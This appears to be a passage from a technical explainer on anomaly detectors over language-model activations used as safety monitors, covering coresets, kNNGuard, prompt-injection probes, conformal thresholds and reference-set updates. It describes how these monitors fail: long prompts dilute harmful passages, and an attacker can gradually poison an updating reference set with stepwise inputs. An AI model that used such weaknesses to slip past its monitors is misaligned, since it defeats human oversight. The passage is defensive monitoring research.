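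**Product quantization** compresses the stored activations. For example, it can cut a vector of 4,096 coordinates into 512 pieces of eight and replace each piece with the index of the closest match among 256 typical pieces. Each index fits in one byte, so a million activations take 0.5 GB instead of 8.2 GB. To score a new activation, the software makes a table of the distances from each of its pieces to all 256 typical ones, then adds up 512 table entries for every stored activation. On 200 million image descriptors, *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (2016) found that graph search was much faster and more accurate than product quantization but needed significantly more memory.

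Researchers usually judge approximate search methods by how many true neighbours they find. An anomaly detector needs only the distance, so returning a neighbour that is slightly too far away does little harm. Inverted lists and graphs that store the original vectors search only part of the reference set, so they can overestimate the k-th distance but never underestimate it. Overestimates make anomalies easier to catch. They could also cause false alarms on normal inputs, but the operator can allow for this by setting the threshold with the same approximate search.

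Anomalies probably produce more such errors than normal inputs. The search methods assume that new vectors resemble the stored ones, and Douze and colleagues tested them only on vectors from the same source. *RoarGraph* (2024) studied searches across two types of data, such as text and images, where this assumption fails. In one example, an inverted-list search had to scan five clusters to find all five nearest neighbours of an out-of-distribution vector, compared with two for an in-distribution one. Graph searches also needed longer paths for out-of-distribution vectors. These vectors came from normal search requests rather than network failures, but the geometric problem should be similar for an activation far from the reference set.

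Product quantization is riskier for a detector, because compression can make a distance too small as well as too large. *OOD-DiskANN* (2022) also found that the usual versions of product quantization handle out-of-distribution searches poorly. PatchCore, a system for finding defects in photographs of manufactured products, provides the clearest measurement of the effect on anomaly detection.

### Coresets

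Roth, Pemula and colleagues introduced PatchCore in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021). PatchCore stores activations from patches of defect-free photographs, measures how far each patch of a new photograph is from its nearest stored patch, and bases the photograph's score on the largest of these distances. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), 200 to 300 photographs of one product yield about 200,000 stored patches.

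PatchCore shrinks the reference set to a coreset, a subset chosen so that every original activation has a close representative in it. Finding the best subset is intractable, so PatchCore builds one greedily, repeatedly adding the activation farthest from all those already chosen.

Suppose we keep only two of the ten points on the line. If the greedy method starts at −3.2, it next picks 3.2. Every trusted point is then within 0.4 of a stored one, while the anomaly at 0 is 3.2 away, so the detector still works. Random sampling, however, picks both points from the same group 44% of the time. If it picks −3.0 and −2.9, an ordinary activation at 3.0 scores higher (5.9) than the anomaly at 0 (2.9).

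If every original activation is within a distance $r$ of one kept in the coreset, removing the others can increase the distance from any new activation to its nearest neighbour by at most $r$. Random sampling has no such bound (*LUMIN*, 2026), but choosing the sample requires no distance calculations.

On photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, Roth and colleagues found almost no loss from a coreset:

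| Stored patches | AUROC | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.991 | 0.60 s |
| 10% coreset | 0.990 | 0.22 s |
| 1% coreset | 0.990 | 0.17 s |
| All, with inverted lists and product quantization | 0.980 | more than 0.17 s |

Approximate search lowered AUROC by 0.011, which more than doubled the gap to a perfect score. PatchCore's AUROC for locating defects within a photograph fell only from 0.980 to 0.979. The difference may be because a photograph's score depends on its most extreme patch, so a large error on a single patch can cause a false alarm. A monitor that takes the highest score over all the tokens in a response would have the same weakness.

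These photographs probably suit coresets unusually well, because pictures of the same product are nearly alike. Fewer than 30% of the stored patches were ever used to score the test photographs, compared with nearly 95% when using a 1% coreset.

Roth and colleagues found that coresets did better than random samples. In more varied driving scenes, however, Galesso and colleagues found that the two performed similarly once the reference set was large enough. Which did better on smaller sets depended on the network. They also tried a separate coreset for each category of object and preferred it, partly because it was faster to build.

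*LUMIN* puts the time needed to choose a coreset at order $n^2$, for calculating the distance between every pair of activations. Fewer calculations are needed if one records each activation's distance to the nearest one chosen so far and updates it after each choice. Reducing a million activations to 10,000 then takes ten billion distance calculations, the same as 10,000 exact k-NN searches over the full set, so the coreset saves computation overall only after roughly that many scores. Galesso and colleagues judged that choosing a coreset of a million activations would take too much computation, and tested only random sampling at that size.

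Coresets have two disadvantages for a safety monitor. The greedy method tends to select extreme activations, so it will almost certainly keep a stray anomaly in the reference set, whereas a random 1% sample would probably drop it. A coreset is also spread more evenly than the original data, so the k-NN distance no longer estimates density and one can't simply reduce $k$ in proportion to the coreset's size.

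Kernel PCA avoids storing activations. It passes each activation through a fixed nonlinear function, finds the main directions in which the transformed reference set varies, and scores a new activation by how badly those directions reconstruct it. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports scoring times below 1 ms and less than 100 MiB of memory on ImageNet. An earlier paper, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), reports better average detection than k-NN on a network trained in the ordinary way. Kernel PCA doesn't assume that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, so an operator can avoid that assumption without storing a large reference set.

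### How many activations does each method need?

For k-NN, the effect of adding reference activations depends on their intrinsic dimension $m$. The probability that a reference activation lies within a short distance $r$ of a given normal one is roughly proportional to $r^m$. The distance to the nearest of $n$ reference activations is therefore roughly proportional to $n^{-1/m}$, so halving it takes about $2^m$ times as many activations.

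| Intrinsic dimension | Data needed to halve the distance | Reduction in distance from 100 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times as much | 60% |
| 10 | 1,024 times as much | 37% |
| 20 | about a million times as much | 21% |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ times as much | 9% |

As the reference set grows, normal activations get closer to their nearest neighbours in it, while an anomaly in an empty region stays about as far away. Anomalies therefore stand out more, but the improvement is slow unless the activations have low intrinsic dimension.

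The stronger reason for a large reference set is to include rare kinds of normal input. If one request in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a random set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A random set of a million contains about 100, enough for a detector with $k=10$ to treat such requests as normal. A smaller set could include these requests if the operator deliberately collected examples.

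The number of activations the Gaussian detector needs depends instead on the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, 4,097 activations are enough to make the covariance matrix invertible, but reducing the average error in the squared distance to 10% takes about 45,000, even if the data are Gaussian. A detector that uses only the variances needs far fewer. With 200 activations, the number Min and colleagues used for their language-model detector, the typical error in each variance is about 10% for Gaussian data.

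A k-NN detector runs on any reference set with at least $k$ activations, and 200 activations take up only 1.6 MB. With PatchCore, Roth and colleagues matched the best earlier results using only a fifth of the defect-free photographs. An isolation forest needs 256 activations to fill one tree and can use at most 25,600. More data than that helps only if the operator grows more trees or uses larger samples, and larger samples weaken the forest's protection against clustered anomalies in the reference set.

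## What happens when ordinary inputs differ from the reference set?

An ordinary input that resembles nothing in the reference set gets a high anomaly score, because these detectors measure difference, not harm. In the ten-point example, a harmless new kind of request with an activation at 6 has a k-NN distance of 2.8, the same as an attack at 6. An assistant's users might start writing in another language or pasting in long documents, and a detector could flag all of these inputs.

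Training on labelled attacks doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied linear classifiers that look for injected instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an AI agent reads. At the default threshold, classifiers trained in the standard way flagged 80% (the median over six models) of conversations that matched an attack but lacked the injection. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices that used the attack's formatting.

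The standard training data made these false alarms likely. In that data, seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length separated attacks from the other examples with an AUROC of at least 0.96, without any information from inside the model. When Kale and Vishwanath added matching harmless cases to the training data, the two false-alarm rates fell to 17% and 11%. A k-NN distance isn't trained, so it can't learn to ignore position or length, and its reference set has to cover harmless variation in both.

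### How kNNGuard classifies a prompt

Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, describe a guardrail that an operator can adapt to a new use by changing its stored examples. It stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts and works as follows:

1. Put an instruction describing the classification task in front of each stored prompt, run the language model, and keep the last token's hidden state at nine evenly spaced layers.
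2. At each layer, standardize the coordinates over the 100 examples and then apply L2 normalization.
3. Process the new prompt in the same way, using the stored means and standard deviations, and find its 13 nearest examples by cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity).
4. Let these neighbours vote, with closer ones counting for more.
5. Average the votes over the layers, giving more weight to layers that separate the stored allowed and rejected prompts better.

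If $d_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a rejected example and 0 for an allowed one, the score at one layer is

$$s=\frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}.$$

Suppose nine rejected examples are each 0.7 away and four allowed examples are each 0.5 away. The rejected examples have a total weight of 9/0.7 = 12.9 and the allowed examples 4/0.5 = 8, so the score is 12.9/20.9 = 0.62.

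If all 13 distances doubled, the score would still be 0.62. kNNGuard is therefore a classifier that uses labelled examples, like SALLIE, rather than a pure anomaly detector.

The full version runs a second vote using vectors from a small text encoder. It uses whichever vote is clearly more decisive, and blends the two if neither is.

*kNNGuard* (2026), a post by Mindgard, which developed the method with Lancaster University, reports that this version averaged an F1 score of 87.4% over six tasks. (F1 is high only if a detector catches most bad prompts and most of the prompts it rejects are bad.) On two coding tasks and a medical one, where the guardrail mainly had to recognise off-topic prompts, F1 was between 95% and 99%, and the guardrail wrongly flagged at most 0.9% of allowed prompts. The overall average implies an average of about 77% for the other three tasks: general safety, jailbreaks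 and prompt injections.

### Longer prompts

Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested what happens when the stored examples are short and the new prompts are long. He used two language models with about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, and two tasks. One was to recognise harmful content. The other was to detect hallucinations, here meaning answers that a supplied passage doesn't support. All stored examples had at most 256 tokens. These are the AUROCs for the vote on hidden states, averaged over the two models:

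| Length of new prompt | Harmful content | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens | 0.742 | 0.994 |
| 257 to 1,000 tokens | 0.682 | 0.710 |
| Over 1,000 tokens | 0.554 | 0.556 |

On the longest prompts, detection was barely better than chance. Ronchetti attributes this to a shift in the hidden states as prompts get longer. On the hallucination task with Qwen, the average distance to the 13 nearest examples rose from 0.71 to 0.87. The shift also affected harmless inputs. For new inputs with supported answers, the cosine similarity between their mean activation and the mean of the stored ones fell from 0.84 when the new inputs were short to 0.26 when they were long.

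Standardizing activations with statistics from short prompts does not remove the shift that long prompts cause. If long prompts raise every coordinate by one standard deviation and otherwise vary as much as short ones, the shift makes up half of the standardized vector's expected squared length. The nearest neighbours then depend partly on prompt length, even though the shift is the same for harmful and harmless prompts. Standardizing with the mean of long prompts would remove the shift.

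A detector that uses only k-NN distance would raise false alarms under the same shift. Suppose the distances of ordinary short prompts follow a Gaussian with mean 0.71 and standard deviation 0.05. A threshold of about 0.79 accepts 95% of them. If ordinary long prompts average 0.87 with the same spread, the detector flags about 94% of them.

The shift can't be the whole explanation, though. With Qwen, inputs of medium length were even less similar to the stored ones (0.18) than long inputs were, yet detection worked better on them. Ronchetti also suggests that a single vector for thousands of tokens dilutes the signal from one harmful passage. He tried several remedies, with these results on prompts of over 1,000 tokens:

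| Stored examples and scoring | Harmful content | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Short and long examples in one set | 0.672 | 0.570 |
| Separate sets for short and long prompts | 0.722 | 0.607 |
| Separate sets, scoring at every 256th token | 0.828 | 0.562 |

With separate sets, the detector chooses a set by the length of the new prompt and uses that set's means and standard deviations. The last method scores the hidden state at every 256th token and averages the two highest scores, so a harmful passage in the middle can still stand out. The model computes these hidden states anyway, so the method needs no extra runs.

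Scoring hidden states from earlier positions doesn't help detect hallucinations, because the answer comes at the end of the prompt and those states contain no information about it. Even the best result, 0.607, is too low for practical use.

The hallucination results also confound length with subject matter, because the short examples came from HaluEval and the long ones from PubMedQA and RAGTruth. On inputs of medium length, separate sets lowered AUROC from 0.710 to 0.649, whereas the mixed set raised it to 0.853. Ronchetti's explanation is that many medium inputs fall in the gap between the short and long examples. The mixed set also covered all three sources, which may have helped as much as covering both lengths.

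In this test, the text encoder's vote detected harmful content better than hidden states did. It reached 0.894 on long prompts when its stored examples were also long, although the encoder read only the first 256 tokens of each text. Because of this limit, it always compared texts of similar length, and in this dataset the harmful subject was usually apparent from the beginning.

Long inputs are also difficult for trained classifiers. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) introduces a new type of classifier for monitoring the company's models, partly because existing classifiers generalised less well to long prompts.

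### Setting the threshold

A conformal p-value turns the scores of held-out normal inputs into a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the anomaly scores of $n$ normal inputs that are not in the reference set. In the form that Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, use, the p-value of a new activation $z$ is

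$$p(z)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s(z)\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the held-out inputs that score at least as high as $z$. The operator flags $z$ if $p(z)\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate to allow.

Suppose four of 999 held-out inputs score at least as high as the new input. Then $p=5/1{,}000=0.005$, and a detector with $\alpha=0.01$ flags the new input. If 20 score at least as high, $p=0.021$ and the detector does not flag it.

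The guarantee holds because a new input that is normal and comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking (assuming no ties). The detector flags it only in the top ten places, so the probability of a false alarm is 1%. This works for any score, including a k-NN distance or an isolation forest's score, but it doesn't guarantee how many anomalies the detector catches.

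Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that the guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets. An operator has only one set, and the true false-alarm rate for that set follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. In the example, the parameters are 10 and 990, so the average rate is 1%, but there is about a 7% chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5%.

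A change in ordinary inputs is a bigger problem, because the ranks are then no longer equally likely. Suppose 10% of the traffic becomes a harmless new kind of request that always scores above the threshold. The false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 1% = 10.9%. The test is still statistically right, since these requests don't come from the old distribution. But the operator wanted to detect failures, and the p-value measures only how unusual an input is.

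One remedy is to calibrate separately for each known kind of input, such as short and long prompts. This matters even more for detectors that score a prompt in several places. A 6,400-token prompt has 25 windows of 256 tokens. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm and one alarm were enough to flag the prompt, 22% of normal prompts would be flagged. Calibrating on held-out prompts of the same length, scored the same way, would correct for this.

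A shift can also make a detector miss attacks. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple text classifier on some applications and used it on others, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of normal tool outputs. The classifier caught 87% of successful attacks with a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, but only 38% with the threshold from the training applications. Recalibrating doesn't always increase detection, however. Their improved classifier, which used hidden states, caught 74% with the new application's threshold and 82% with the one from the training applications.

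When a detector's threshold is recalibrated on live traffic, undetected anomalies may be mixed in with the "normal" scores. Bashari and colleagues find that this usually makes the threshold too strict. They tested a detector on activations from a ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a target false-alarm rate of 1%. When 5% of the held-out images were anomalies, the actual false-alarm rate was 0.4%. With a clean held-out set, the same detector would have caught almost twice as many anomalies.

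Deleting the highest 5% of the held-out scores raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%, because some of those scores belonged to normal images. Having a person label the 50 highest-scoring images and removing only the true anomalies kept the rate at 0.8%, and detection was 1.8 times as high as with the contaminated set.

### How many alarms are real?

Even a correctly calibrated detector can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are anomalies, and the detector catches a share $t$ of them with a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

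$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If one input in 10,000 is an anomaly and the detector catches 95% of anomalies, it catches 95 of the 100 anomalies in a million inputs.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million | Real alarms | Held-out inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% | 19 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 9,999 |

The first row uses the 95% threshold behind the usual FPR95 figures. The last column follows from the smallest possible p-value, $1/(n+1)$, because with fewer held-out inputs the detector could never flag anything at that rate. These are minimums, and the true rate would still vary a lot around the target. The table also relies on the optimistic assumption that the detector still catches 95% of anomalies at the stricter thresholds.

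The consequences of an alarm depend on what it triggers. Kale and Vishwanath consider a first filter that passes suspicious tool outputs to a slower check, which takes about one second per output. With attacks in 1% of outputs, the standard classifier at its default threshold sends 315,000 of every million to the second check, which takes about 88 hours. At least 96% of those sent are harmless. Their improved training data reduced the number sent to 74,000 and the time to about 21 hours. An unsupervised distance could also serve as such a filter, but it would be a poor basis for blocking users automatically.

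An operator who reviews inputs in batches can limit the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false alarms at or below $q$, again on average over held-out sets and without any shift. But flagging 100 inputs out of a million with $q=10\%$ requires p-values of at most 0.00001, which requires at least 99,999 held-out normal inputs.

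### Updating the reference set

When ordinary use changes, the operator can add recent inputs to the reference set. *Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that a fixed memory is of limited use when the data drift, and that the memory needs an update strategy. *MemStream* (2021), a nearest-neighbour detector for streams of records, replaces the oldest entries in its memory first.

Adding every recent input to the reference set would make repeated attacks look normal. Adding only inputs with low scores keeps out obvious anomalies, but also excludes the new kinds of ordinary input that made the update necessary. In the ten-point example, a rule that adds only activations with a distance below 1 would never add harmless requests with a distance of 6.

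The same rule can let an attacker gradually extend the reference set towards an attack. With $k=1$, an activation at 4.1 is 0.9 from the trusted point at 3.2, so the detector adds it to the reference set. It then adds one at 5.0, which is 0.9 from 4.1, and one at 5.9, which is 0.9 from 5.0. An attack at 6.0 then scores only 0.1. A larger $k$ makes this harder, because each step requires several inputs.

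*MemStream* discounts neighbours in its score so that the memory can recover from anomalies that enter it. Replacing old entries also eventually removes these anomalies, but an attacker can replenish them by continuing to send similar inputs. Replacement may also remove rare kinds of ordinary input from the memory.

The operator could have a person check samples of the flagged inputs and add only the harmless ones to the reference set. This is slower, but a person can distinguish unusual but harmless inputs from attacks. It is the normal way to adapt kNNGuard, because each stored example needs a label. Mindgard reports that processing 100 labelled examples takes about eight seconds. Labelling them takes longer, and a reviewer may not recognise a failure that nobody has seen before.

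Every update also changes the distances, so the operator has to reset the threshold using held-out inputs. Retraining the model changes the activations, so the operator has to recompute the whole reference set. Keeping the original trusted inputs lets the operator do this and also check for gradual poisoning. In the example above, the attack at 6.0 scores 0.1 against the updated set but 2.8 against the original.
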